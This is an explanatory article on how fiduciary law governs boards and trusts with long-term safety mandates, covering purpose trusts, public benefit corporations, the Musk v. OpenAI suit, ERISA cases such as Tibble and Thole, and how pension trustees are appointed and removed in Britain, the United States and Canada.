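# Fiduciary oversight of boards and trusts with long-term safety mandates

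## What a fiduciary is, and who can hold one to account

A fiduciary is someone who holds power for the sake of others. Trustees, company directors and guardians are fiduciaries, and each has a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to use that power with care and for the benefit of those others, not their own. Most fiduciary duties concern household matters, such as an inheritance or a pension. But some companies give a board, a committee or a trust the duty to place safety or a public mission ahead of profit, and they intend the duty to last for many years. Companies with bodies of this kind include the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as makers of medicines and ice cream.

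A board or trust with a long-term safety mandate protects people who did not choose it and cannot remove it, and many of them may not exist yet. This makes enforcement harder, because fiduciary law relies heavily on the beneficiary. It works most simply when a living person can read the accounts, notice that something is wrong and go to court. If the beneficiary is the public, or people born in 2080, somebody else has to watch for problems and sue, and the legal form the founders chose determines who that is.

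### The duties of trustees and directors

Suppose a woman leaves $50,000 to pay for her nephew's schooling. He is nine, so her will places the money with a neighbour, who must look after it until the fees are due. She has set up a trust, with herself as settlor, the neighbour as trustee and the nephew as beneficiary. A beneficiary is the person, group or purpose for whose sake a fiduciary holds power. Her will could also provide for the nephew's future children. Under the New Mexico Legislature's *Uniform Trust Code*, one state's version of a national model, beneficiaries include anyone with a present or future interest in a trust, even if that interest depends on later events.

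The neighbour owes the nephew a duty of loyalty. He must act only for the nephew and avoid or manage conflicts of interest, so he cannot lend the school money to his own garage. Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, has a strict version of the rule. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee*, a trustee must answer to the beneficiary for any profit he makes from running the trust, even if he has breached no duty, unless the law or the trust's terms expressly permit the conduct that earned it.

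He also owes a duty of prudence: he must decide with the care, skill and inquiry of a competent person in the same role. The duty concerns how he decides, not the results. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, the test of an investment is what the trustee knew or should have known when he made it. If he chose sensibly and the market fell, he does not have to repay the nephew for the loss. He also has a continuing duty to monitor his earlier choices.

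If the neighbour breaks one of these duties, or plans to, the nephew can ask a Delaware judge to order the trustee to do his job, forbid the planned breach, make him produce accounts, or suspend or remove him. The nephew can also hold him liable for the loss or for any profit he made from the breach. Under the Delaware Code, the nephew generally has one year to sue after he receives a report that adequately discloses the facts, so a beneficiary who doesn't read the trustee's reports can lose a claim he never knew he had.

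A company director does similar work for a different beneficiary. Stockholders elect the board, which manages the company's business or directs those who do. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and that the ultimate purpose of their decisions is to increase stockholder value. A director who gave up profit to help strangers, with no benefit to the company even in the long run, would have a weak legal defense.

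### Who can enforce a trust

A trust for named people usually needs no outsider to oversee it, because a beneficiary, such as a nephew, has money at stake and a right to sue.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), the model New Mexico drew on, treats a trust as charitable if its purpose is to relieve poverty, advance education or religion, promote health, serve governmental purposes or otherwise benefit the community. These categories go back to an English statute of 1601. Because no particular member of the community owns the benefit, the state's attorney general can enforce the trust, as can anyone a court regards as having a special interest in it. The code also lets the settlor enforce it, which an older rule did not allow.

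Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known recent attempt by a private person to hold a charity to its mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had enriched themselves at the charity's expense when OpenAI took on a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found after about 90 minutes that he had sued too late, having known of the conduct as early as 2021, and the judge adopted the finding. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the verdict form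 covered only the time limit, so neither judge nor jury decided whether anyone had betrayed the mission. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk's suit against OpenAI was decided on timing, so it is weak evidence about whether donors can enforce a charity's purpose, but it does illustrate why the law is wary of letting them try. Musk had by then founded xAI, a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt at sabotage. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had themselves negotiated with OpenAI over the restructuring, and Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* described the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. If other judges share that hesitation, the terms an attorney general accepts will in practice settle most such disputes.

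A purpose trust is a trust that pursues a stated purpose instead of benefiting named persons. A common example is money left for the care of a dog. The dog cannot sue, and the attorney general has no role because caring for one family's pet is not a charitable purpose. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws noted in its comments that nobody could enforce such a trust at common law, and lawyers called it "honorary". Under its model code, the trust document can name a person to enforce the trust. If it names nobody, a court can appoint someone, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare may ask it to. For purposes other than the care of animals, the code suggests a 21-year limit on enforcement.

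Delaware's statute on purpose trusts, which Counsel Stack reprints, contains no such time limit and allows any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. The person who polices the trust is called the "enforcer" and is normally a fiduciary too. If the trust document names no enforcer, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's trust and company cases, can appoint one. The document may also give the enforcer or some other person exclusive standing, meaning that nobody else can sue to enforce the trust's terms. Another provision of the Delaware Code lets a settlor designate enforcers who are not yet born, which suits very long mandates.

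Under the same statute, anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer must, by default, have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest". Neighbours might qualify if the trust maintains a garden. But if its purpose is the good of humanity, the rule on its plain reading excludes nearly everyone the trust is meant to benefit, leaving enforcement to the settlor and anyone named in the trust document.

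### The public benefit corporation

Founders can also write a mission into the company itself. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to.

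The directors must strike this balance, but most of the people it affects cannot make them do it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Plaintiffs would therefore need $200 million of stock in a private company worth $10 billion, but only $2 million if the same company were listed. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

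In July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery issued the first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. A private PBC had run short of capital and turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on its board. A special committee of independent directors negotiated the terms. The investors received debt they could convert into shares, which would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee had not properly checked whether better financing was available on the market.

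That complaint would be a serious one in an ordinary corporation. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case, directors who sell control of a company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that this cannot be PBC directors' only aim, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. He then applied a safe harbour in the PBC statute, which protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested. They had also argued only about money and had not challenged the committee's handling of the other interests, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors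 of PBCs* (2026). The court dismissed their claims. It left open whether judges might review a future sale more strictly, by asking whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

The ruling helps a director who wants to weigh the mission against the price, but does little for anyone who wants to force a reluctant director to do so. A board that gave safety only slight weight could probably rely on the same provision for protection, if it acted on good information and had no conflict of interest.

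### What to ask of an oversight body

Legal form settles who may go to court. It leaves open most of what decides whether a body can do its job from day to day. An early attempt to set out those choices came from Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*. By an ethics board they meant any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and they asked what its responsibilities should be, what legal structure it should have, who should sit on it, how it should decide and whether its decisions should bind, and what resources it needs. The paper appeared in April 2023, seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, and it weighs the options by argument, since there was little experience to go on. With its list and the rules on enforcement together, six questions bring out what a given body amounts to:

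- What does the mandate say? A duty to consider safety and a duty to put safety first can lead to opposite votes on the same evidence.
- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? Google announced an external advisory council on AI and shut it down a week later, after an outcry over some of the people it had chosen.
- How long do members serve? Someone who needs reappointment next spring has a reason to please whoever does the reappointing.
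- What do members learn, and what staff do they have? Schuett and colleagues observed that many company directors work part-time and rely on information from the managers they oversee. An outside body can easily be worse placed.
- What can they stop? Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years and then announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Resignation drew attention to the plan, but it also effectively ended the board.
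- Who can sue the members or dismiss them if they fail?

### Independence against accountability

Good answers to some of these questions are bad answers to others. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant give a retired engineer a veto over every restart after a shutdown, and agree in writing that nobody may remove her, so that nobody can pressure her. In her first winter, the managers want to restart before a repair is complete. She refuses, and because they cannot replace her, the repair gets done. Ten years later, she has stopped reading the inspection reports and signs whatever arrives, and neither the managers nor the families who live downwind can replace her.

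Delaware trust law permits something close to this. Under the Delaware Code, a trust document may narrow a trustee's duties and restrict the grounds for removal, but it cannot excuse a trustee's own wilful misconduct or prevent a court from removing the trustee for it. Wilful misconduct covers only intentional wrongdoing that is malicious, or that aims to defraud or to gain an unconscionable advantage. Negligence, gross negligence and recklessness do not qualify, so if the engineer were a trustee under a document with such restrictions, she could stay in her position.

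Founders can guard against this with short terms, review by fellow trustees, or a right for some outsider to sue. Each of these gives someone power over the trustee, often the same person whose pressure the trustee should resist. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lists among the trust's safeguards a right of enforcement for the company and for long-standing stockholders, who are well informed and can afford lawyers but also have a financial stake in the outcome. An enforcer with no stake in the company would not have that conflict, but someone would still have to choose the enforcer, pay for the lawsuits and notice if the enforcer stopped paying attention.

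## What pension law requires of trustees

Pension trustees and safety boards both make choices now for people who will feel the results decades later. Legislatures and courts have worked out the duties of pension trustees in great detail, so those duties are a useful model for safety boards. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private employers' pension plans. It starts from the ordinary duties of a trustee and adds a federal regulator and a right to sue in federal court.

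### The duties under ERISA

ERISA's version of the duty of loyalty is the exclusive-purpose rule. A fiduciary must act solely in the interest of the plan's members and their beneficiaries, and for the exclusive purpose of providing them with benefits and paying the plan's reasonable expenses. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" means financial benefits, such as retirement income. A trustee therefore can't accept a lower return to keep the members' factory open, even if the members value their jobs more than a slightly larger pension.

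ERISA also imposes a trustee's ordinary duty of prudence, and the standard is the care expected of someone who knows the field. Judge Milan Smith (2016) explained in *Tibble v. Edison International* that courts consider both the merits of a transaction and how thoroughly the fiduciary investigated it.

Whether a person has these duties depends on what he does, whatever his title. In guidance from 1975, the Department of Labor gave the example of two employees who are both called "benefit supervisor". One works out each member's pension from a fixed formula, so he has no discretion and is not a fiduciary. The other has the final say when a member disputes a claim, so he is a fiduciary. Someone who only makes recommendations to others about running the plan is not a fiduciary.

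A fiduciary who breaches these duties is personally liable. A court can order the fiduciary to restore the plan's losses and hand over any improper profits, and can remove the fiduciary from the post, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out in her dissent in *Thole v. U. S. Bank N. A.* (2020). The Secretary of Labor, a plan member or another fiduciary may sue.

### Tibble v. Edison International

The leading case on the duty to monitor concerned a small difference in mutual fund fees. Edison International, the parent of a California electricity company, offered its employees a 401(k) plan, in which each employee's retirement benefit depends on the value of their own account. The plan's fiduciaries chose "retail" shares of several mutual funds in 1999 and of more funds in 2002. Large investors could buy "institutional" shares of the same funds, with the same investments but annual fees 0.18 to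 0.4 percentage points lower.

A difference of 0.4 percentage points in yearly fees adds up to a lot of money over a working life. In Smith's example, an employee who invests $10,000 for 40 years at a 7% return ends up with $100,175 if the yearly fee is 1%, but $85,198 if it is 1.4%.

Edison had some reason to keep the retail funds. Miller & Chevalier's *10 Years After* explains that the funds passed part of their fees back to cover the plan's record-keeping, which Edison would otherwise have paid for. The trial judge found that this money had not motivated the fiduciaries. He also found no evidence that they had considered the cheaper share class when they added the funds.

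A group of employees sued in August 2007. ERISA generally bars a claim six years after the breach, and the fiduciaries had added some of the funds in 1999. The trial court ruled for the employees on the newer funds, but held that they could challenge the older ones only if circumstances had changed enough to require a full review. Two of those funds had changed their names and a third had moved from small companies to medium-sized ones. The judge found that the new names did not require one and that Edison had responded adequately to the change in strategy. The appeals court agreed, which seemed to mean that employees could no longer challenge a poor choice if nobody complained for six years.

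In May 2015 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the ruling. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a trustee has a "continuing duty to monitor trust investments and remove imprudent ones", which is separate from the duty to choose well at the outset. Keeping an imprudent investment can therefore be a separate breach, with its own six-year limit for bringing a claim. The employees could sue over what the fiduciaries had failed to do since August 2001, regardless of what had happened in 1999.

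The Court said a trustee must consider all the trust's investments systematically and at regular intervals, and must ordinarily dispose of unsuitable ones within a reasonable time. How often and how closely the trustee must look depends on the circumstances. Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, thought the Court had left one dispute unresolved. Edison accepted a duty to monitor but said it had to re-examine a fund only after a significant change, while the employees wanted continuing supervision. When the case returned to the appeals court, Smith read the Supreme Court as having rejected Edison's position. He added that trustees must watch costs during these reviews and use the plan's bargaining power to get better terms.

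The trial judge, Stephen Wilson, ruled again in August 2017, ten years to the day after the employees sued. By then Edison had conceded that it was wrong not to consider the institutional shares. Wilson found breaches over all 17 funds still in dispute. For 14 of them the breach ran from 16 August 2001, the earliest date the time limit allowed, and for the other three from the day a cheaper share class became available. The two sides agreed that the plan lost $7.5 million up to 2011, when the fiduciaries removed the funds.

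According to PLANADVISER's *Another Tibble vs. Edison Decision Handed Down In District Court*, Wilson accepted that a reasonable fiduciary might discover a problem only at a scheduled review, or might suspect one and wait for the review to confirm it. This did not excuse Edison, because its fiduciaries had always known, or should have known, that institutional shares existed.

*Tibble* was an easy case on the merits because the better choice was the same product at a lower price. Nobody had to predict anything or weigh one risk against another. The ruling establishes that trustees must keep reviewing their investments, but it gives much less guidance on what a careful trustee should conclude when the evidence is mixed.

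A separate time limit reduces the protection that members get from the continuing duty. Once a member actually knows of a breach, she has three years to sue, and later breaches of the same kind do not restart that period. The Edison employees could rely on the six-year rule because the courts found no undisputed evidence that they had known how the fiduciaries chose the funds. An employee who reads about a failure in the newspaper and waits four years may lose her claim even though the failure continues.

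### Reviewing the people one appoints

Most trustees hire a manager to pick investments, and a company's directors often appoint the trustees or the committee that does the hiring. Each appointment could let whoever made it claim that someone else was now responsible.

In its 1975 guidance, the Department of Labor said that anyone who appoints trustees or other fiduciaries should review their performance "at reasonable intervals". The review should be thorough enough to show whether the fiduciaries have followed the plan's terms and the law, and whether they are meeting the plan's needs. The department declined to prescribe one procedure, because plans differ. A plan with $2 million in two index funds, for example, needs less attention than one that owns office buildings in nine countries.

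Company directors who choose a plan's fiduciaries and decide whether to keep them are fiduciaries themselves, but only for those decisions. They are responsible for choosing the wrong people or leaving them in place and, in some circumstances, for helping with or concealing another fiduciary's breach. They don't have to review each trade. The same reasoning applies to a committee that hires an investment manager. Altholz (2025), in *Benefits Law Update*, wrote that the committee must evaluate the manager regularly and make sure the fees remain reasonable.

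Suppose the trustee of a bus company's pension plan hires a firm to manage $40 million. In January 2023 he interviews three firms, checks their records and references, and signs a contract with one of them at a fee of 0.6% a year. Over the next two years he receives three warnings:

- In September 2023 a quarterly statement shows that the firm has charged at a rate of 0.9%. He calls the firm, which admits the mistake and refunds $30,000. He asks how it happened and checks the next two statements himself. A court would probably find nothing wrong with this.
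- In May 2024 the woman who runs the portfolio leaves, and two of her analysts go with her. The trustee has a full review planned for July, so he adds the departures to the agenda and asks for her successor's record. Waiting two months is probably acceptable, since the departures give him a reason to look closely but do not show that the investments are bad. If July passed and he never raised the matter, he would be in a weaker position.
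- In January 2025 the plan's auditor writes that the firm has put a quarter of the money into property loans, which the contract forbids. He files the letter and does nothing. By December the loans have lost $3 million of their value.

A court would ask what the trustee knew on each date and what a prudent person would have done with that knowledge. His careful search in 2023 is a good defense against a complaint about the appointment, but not against one about the auditor's letter. A prudent trustee would have called the firm within days and either made it sell the loans or replaced it. If a sale in February would have avoided $2.5 million of the loss, he could owe the plan about that much. He would not owe the other $500,000 on this ground if it was already unavoidable when the letter arrived.

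If the loans had happened to rise in value, the trustee would have neglected his duty just as badly, but the members would have had no loss to recover. The Secretary of Labor could still have sought his removal, but it is less clear whether the members could have.

### Thole v. U.S. Bank and suing before a loss

James Thole and Sherry Smith retired from U.S. Bank with defined-benefit pensions, which pay a fixed sum each month for life regardless of how the plan's investments perform. Thole received $2,198.38 a month and Smith received $42.26. They claimed that the plan's fiduciaries had put its money into the bank's own mutual funds, paid the bank excessive fees and made imprudent investments. The plan lost $1.1 billion in 2008, and the retirees attributed $748 million of that to mismanagement.

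Both retirees had received every pension payment. While the case was under way, the bank made a large contribution that raised the plan's funding above the legal minimum, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* by Dana Muir recounts. In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the retirees could not sue. The US Constitution lets federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete stake in it, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Thole and Smith would receive the same pensions whether they won or lost. Their lawyers' request for at least $31 million in fees did not count as a concrete stake.

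The retirees replied that a trust's beneficiaries have always been able to sue a disloyal trustee, even if he has cost them nothing. Kavanaugh answered that a defined-benefit pension is closer to a contract. The employer must make up a shortfall and keeps any surplus, so a loss in the fund falls on the employer first. He also refused to let the retirees sue on the plan's behalf, because they had suffered no injury of their own. Congress had given them a right to sue in ERISA, but in his view they still had to show an injury.

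Sotomayor thought this ignored the source of the money. The majority agreed that the retirees had an enforceable right to their monthly payments, and she asked, "Benefits paid from where?" If fiduciaries drain the fund, the promise to pay becomes less reliable long before any retiree misses a payment. She also argued that disloyalty itself injures the beneficiary, which is why trust law lets a beneficiary recover a trustee's improper profit without proving a loss.

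The majority did not completely rule out treating a greater risk of harm as harm. Some outside groups had argued that members should be able to sue if mismanagement was so severe that it substantially raised the risk of both the plan and the employer failing. Kavanaugh noted that the retirees had not relied on that theory and that their complaint did not support it. Underfunding alone would not be enough. A pensioner relying on this theory would have to show that both the plan and the employer were in serious danger, probably using documents that only the fiduciaries hold.

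The retirees had also warned that nobody would police the fiduciaries if members could not. Kavanaugh pointed to employers and their shareholders, who have a financial reason to prevent losses they would have to cover. That incentive works when a manager is careless with the employer's money, but less well when the employer profits from the breach, as the retirees alleged here, or is heading for bankruptcy and will not be able to pay. A federal insurer covers some benefits if a plan fails, but that only shifts part of the loss to the insurer.

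The Labor Department can act earlier than plan members can. Under its enforcement manual, *Fiduciary Investigations Program*, regional offices open cases when they learn of a "possible past or prospective" violation. But the department has limited staff. The government told the Court that the Secretary could not ensure that every fiduciary complied, and about 35 million people had defined-benefit plans. The day after the ruling, lawyers who represent pension members made the same complaint in PLANADVISER's *Plaintiffs’ Attorneys*. These lawyers have an interest in being allowed to sue, but the government's brief supports them on this point.

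*Thole* concerns limits on federal courts that do not bind state courts, so it would not decide whether a beneficiary could sue a Delaware trustee in the Court of Chancery. But it shows that a right to sue can be of no use to the people it was written for when the danger is large, uncertain and still in the future.

### How far trustees may look beyond money

A trustee who takes a long view soon has to consider aims that do not appear in next year's returns. The best-known British case on this involved the mineworkers' pension scheme. It had ten trustees, five appointed by the National Coal Board and five by the National Union of Mineworkers, including the union's president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped increasing its overseas holdings, sold its existing ones when the time was right, and did not invest in energy industries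 that competed with coal.

In *Cowan v. Scargill* (1984), Sir Robert Megarry ruled against Arthur Scargill and the other union-appointed trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme. He held that the best interests of a scheme's beneficiaries are normally their best financial interests, and that trustees must put aside their own political and social views. Scargill argued that a healthy coal industry was good for miners. But many of the beneficiaries were pensioners and widows who no longer depended on the industry, and Megarry thought any benefit to them was too remote.

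Megarry left a narrow exception for cases where all the beneficiaries are adults who strongly condemn, say, alcohol or tobacco. They might be better off with a smaller pension than with one that came from those businesses. He expected such cases to be rare, and the members of a scheme with tens of thousands of people will hardly ever be unanimous in this way.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, offered a more workable test in its 2014 report *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries*. The first step is to decide whether a concern is financial. Trustees should take account of anything financially material to an investment, including risks that may take decades to appear. A pension fund needs no special permission to avoid a mining company whose dams look likely to collapse, because doing so protects its members' money.

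The Commission said trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund. Trustees do not always need to hold a vote to find out what members think. For example, they could reasonably assume that most members object to cluster bombs, which many countries have banned by treaty. Where members are likely to disagree with each other, the Commission expected courts to want trustees to focus on financial factors.

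Since October 2019, British regulations have required most pension schemes that must publish a statement of investment principles to include their policy on considerations that are financially material over a suitable period, including environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and climate change. The schemes must also state how far, if at all, they take account of members' ethical and other non-financial views. Trustees can meet this second requirement by stating that they give those views no weight.

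American law is stricter, because the exclusive-purpose rule protects financial benefits and has no exception for aims the members share. The Labor Department's emphasis has changed from one administration to the next. A 2020 rule required fiduciaries to choose investments on financial grounds, with a narrow exception for ties. Under its 2022 replacement, climate change and other ESG factors may be relevant to risk and return, and fiduciaries could use collateral benefits to choose between investments that serve the plan's financial interests equally well. In May 2025 the department told a federal appeals court that it intended to rescind the 2022 rule and write another. Neither rule let a trustee give up returns for a social goal, so the argument has mostly been about what counts as a financial reason and how much evidence a trustee needs for it.

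*Spence v. American Airlines* tested the boundary in 2025. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued over the airline's 401(k) plan. The plan's core funds were ordinary, but BlackRock managed some of them and voted the shares they held. Spence argued that BlackRock had used those votes to pursue ESG aims and that the airline had let it. BlackRock was also a large shareholder in American Airlines and had helped finance its debt.

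In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor of a federal court in Texas held that the airline and its benefits committee had breached the duty of loyalty by letting the company's own interests and its ties to BlackRock influence how they oversaw the plan. He also held that they had not breached the duty of prudence, because their monitoring matched what other plans did. In September he found that Spence had not proved a loss and awarded no damages, but he ordered changes to how the airline supervised the plan.

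O'Connor's ruling is a trial court decision and does not bind other courts. His findings on conflicts of interest also make it hard to tell how he would have treated a fiduciary with no business ties to BlackRock. But his treatment of prudence matters for any institution in a young field. If courts measure care by what similar institutions do, every institution in an industry can meet the standard even when they all have weak practices.

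### What carries over to a safety mandate

ERISA does not govern a safety committee or a trust that elects a company's directors, but such bodies could adopt its working rules. The most useful rule concerns appointments. A trust that elects directors resembles a company board that appoints pension trustees. The trust need not run the business, but it should regularly check whether the directors are doing what it chose them to do. It should also record each warning it receives and what it did next, because without that record nobody can later tell a reasonable judgment from neglect.

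ERISA's test of who is a fiduciary is less encouraging, because people who only recommend decisions about running a plan do not owe fiduciary duties. If a court applied the same reasoning to a company's safety advisory panel, its members could give careless advice without breaching any fiduciary duty, and managers could ignore good advice without taking any power from the panel.

Other parts of the model depend on features specific to pensions. A plan has a list of its members, so its trustees can write to them and ask whether they share a concern, as the Law Commission's test allows. A board that protects the public has no such list, and the people it protects disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a new medicine or a more capable AI system. People not yet born cannot be consulted. Disagreement among members gives pension trustees a reason to go back to considering financial return,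 but a safety board that did the same would be abandoning its mandate.

Pension losses are also relatively easy to measure. In *Tibble*, the parties could agree on a figure because they could look at what the employees would have earned in institutional shares. When a board approves a product with too little testing, there is no loss to calculate unless something goes wrong, and nobody may ever know how close the product came to causing harm. Any harm that does occur may be far larger than the directors could pay for, and money will not undo a death. The board's duty therefore matters most before the harm occurs, but the pensioners in *Thole* could not sue at that stage.

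The Labor Department partly fills that gap for pensions because it can investigate without waiting for a loss or finding an injured member. The attorney general oversees charities, but no regulator is responsible for checking whether the trustees of a private purpose trust or the directors of a public benefit corporation are keeping to its mission.

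## How pension trustees are chosen and how long they serve

When their term ends, many pension trustees can stay only if whoever chose them approves again. British company schemes reserve some trustee seats for members. The boards of American state funds include public officials, fund members and people from the general public. The fund behind Canada's national pension screens board candidates for financial skill and excludes politicians.

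### British schemes

Many British employers run their pension schemes as trusts and often appoint most of the trustees. The *Pensions Act 2004* requires at least one-third to be member-nominated, and a scheme needs the employer's approval to exceed that share. All current employees in the scheme and all its pensioners, or organisations that represent them, must be able to propose candidates for these seats, and at least some members must take part in the selection. Member-nominated trustees have the same powers as the others and owe their duties to all beneficiaries.

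The one-third rule dates from 1995, but employers could at first opt out if members approved a different arrangement. Most schemes opted out, according to CMS's *Implementing the new member-nominated trustee requirements*. The 2004 Act replaced these rules. The TUC's *The member voice in pensions governance* says ministers also promised trade unions a power to raise the members' share to half. The Act included that power, but the minimum was still one-third in May 2025.

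The Act sets no term of office and no limit on reappointment, so both depend on each scheme's rules. Under the Pensions Regulator's *Arrangements for member-nominated trustee appointments* (2024), a scheme should fill a vacancy within six months and, if too few people come forward, try again within three years. It should tell members how many seats are open, how to nominate someone and who was appointed. The regulator's *Recruitment and appointment to the governing body* (2024) describes stricter rules for some schemes that serve many employers, which must appoint their independent trustees openly and limit how long they stay.

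Removing a member-nominated trustee requires the agreement of all the other trustees, so a single ally can keep one in place. This protects trustees who ask awkward questions about the employer's contributions as well as those who never read the papers. The regulator can suspend or ban a trustee, but only through a process much like a tribunal, with a high standard of proof. In the year before the Department for Work and Pensions published its consultation *Trust-based pension schemes* (2025), the regulator banned one person and suspended nobody. However, it often achieves its aims by negotiating with trustees and employers.

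The members' guarantee has also weakened, because a scheme is exempt if its sole trustee, or every one of its trustees, is independent. About 20% of schemes that promise a fixed pension now have a professional firm as sole trustee. Most people saving into individual accounts under a trust belong to one of about 30 "master trusts", each of which serves many employers. The company that founded or funds the master trust appoints the trustees in many cases, and it may also belong to a group that sells services to the scheme.

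In the same consultation, the department asked whether to limit how long trustees serve or how often a scheme may reappoint them. The consultation closed in March 2026, and the government was still analysing the replies in April.

### American state and local funds

ERISA does not cover American state and city pension funds. Each fund has its own statute or charter, which divides the board among public officials, plan members and the general public. Some officials sit ex officio, meaning the seat comes with another post, such as state treasurer. A governor, mayor or legislative leader appoints others.

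Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2016) found, in a draft of *Political Representation and Governance*, that the pension boards they studied had an average of 9.3 trustees. Officials held about a third of the seats, most of them ex officio. Plan members held 40%, two-thirds of those by election, and members of the public held about a quarter. Pay is low. Ohio's teachers' fund covers only expenses, and Washington's investment board pays trustees from outside government $50 a day.

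Trustees on the same board may be chosen in different ways. For the Texas teachers' fund, the governor appoints two trustees from three candidates nominated by school employees and one from three nominated by university employees. California's teachers' fund has three public representatives, whom the governor appoints and the state senate confirms. In New York City, the heads of the three unions with the most members in the main employees' fund sit on its board automatically.

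No national rule sets these trustees' terms, limits their reappointment or defines the grounds for removing them. An ex officio trustee serves for as long as she holds the underlying office, so a treasurer who loses an election also loses her place on the pension board. Voters who dislike her investment decisions cannot remove her from the board without also removing her as treasurer, and they may well re-elect her because of her record on taxes. Trustees elected by plan members answer to those members. The funds publish annual financial reports that name the trustees and explain how the board is made up.

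Legislatures rarely revisit the rules for choosing pension trustees. Texas fixed the make-up of its teachers' pension board in 1974, and Florida's State Board of Administration has had the same make-up since it was created in 1970.

### Canada's CPP Investments

CPP Investments manages the money of the Canada Pension Plan, the compulsory public pension for most workers outside Quebec. Under the *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* (1997), the organization has 12 directors. The federal cabinet appoints them on the recommendation of the finance minister, who must first consult the participating provinces.

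A nominating committee proposes candidates for the CPP Investments board. The federal government appoints the committee's chair and each participating province appoints one member, according to CPP Investments' *About the Board*. The minister must consider whether the board has enough directors with "proven financial ability or relevant work experience". Federal and provincial employees and legislators cannot serve as directors. The Act reserves no seats for contributors or pensioners.

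Directors serve terms of up to three years, which the cabinet must stagger so that, as far as possible, no more than half end in any one year. They may now serve any number of further terms, but CPP Investment Board's 2006 page *How directors are appointed* gave a maximum of three terms, or nine years. The cabinet can dismiss a director only for cause, although it can replace the directors of most other federal corporations at its discretion. In its early years the board also ran a confidential annual peer review, and the results guided the nominating committee on reappointments (CPP Investment Board, 2004).

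CPP Investments must send an annual report to the federal and provincial finance ministers within 60 days of the end of its financial year, and the federal minister presents it to both houses of Parliament. Every two years it must also hold a public meeting in each participating province, where at least one director or officer answers questions. Contributors can ask questions at these meetings, but they have no vote on whether directors stay. The federal minister must have the organization's systems and practices examined at least once every six years and can order a special audit at any time.

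### How terms affect independence and correction

Suppose a provincial government appoints a five-member board to decide when new dams are safe to fill. Members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each 30 June. A new minister takes office in July 2026 and wants dams filled sooner than the board will allow. He can replace one member each June, so he needs three years, until June 2029, to appoint a majority. If he had taken office just before a term ended, he would have needed a little over two years.

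Now suppose that all five members serve one-year terms ending together on 30 June. The minister can then replace the whole board by July 2027 with a single round of appointments. He may not have to replace anyone, because every member knows that she will need his approval within a year to keep her seat, and some may start approving dams in the spring to get it.

The longer terms protect members from that pressure, but less so as a term nears its end. A member with four years left can refuse the minister with little risk to herself, but one whose term is about to end has a reason to please him if she wants another five years. A rule against reappointment would remove that reason, but the board would then lose every member just as she had gained five years' experience.

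Staggered terms also delay the correction of mistakes. Suppose that in August 2026 inspectors discover that the board has been approving dams without reading the stability reports. A conscientious minister who can replace members only when their terms expire cannot install a new majority until June 2029, and more dams may fill in the meantime. With one-year terms, he could replace the whole board in June 2027.

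A power to remove members for cause can shorten the wait to replace a bad member, because failing to read the reports is neglect that an investigation can prove. Poor judgment is harder to prove, so a member who reads everything but is usually wrong would probably serve out her term. The five-year terms would offer no protection if the minister could dismiss members at will or add seats, since six new members could outvote the original five.

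CPP Investments falls between the two designs. It has 12 directors, and normally no more than six terms end in a year, so a government needs at least two annual rounds of appointments to replace a majority. Parliament fixed the number of seats in the Act, so a minister cannot add more alone. If a term ends and the cabinet appoints nobody, the director stays on, but the cabinet can then name a successor at any time.

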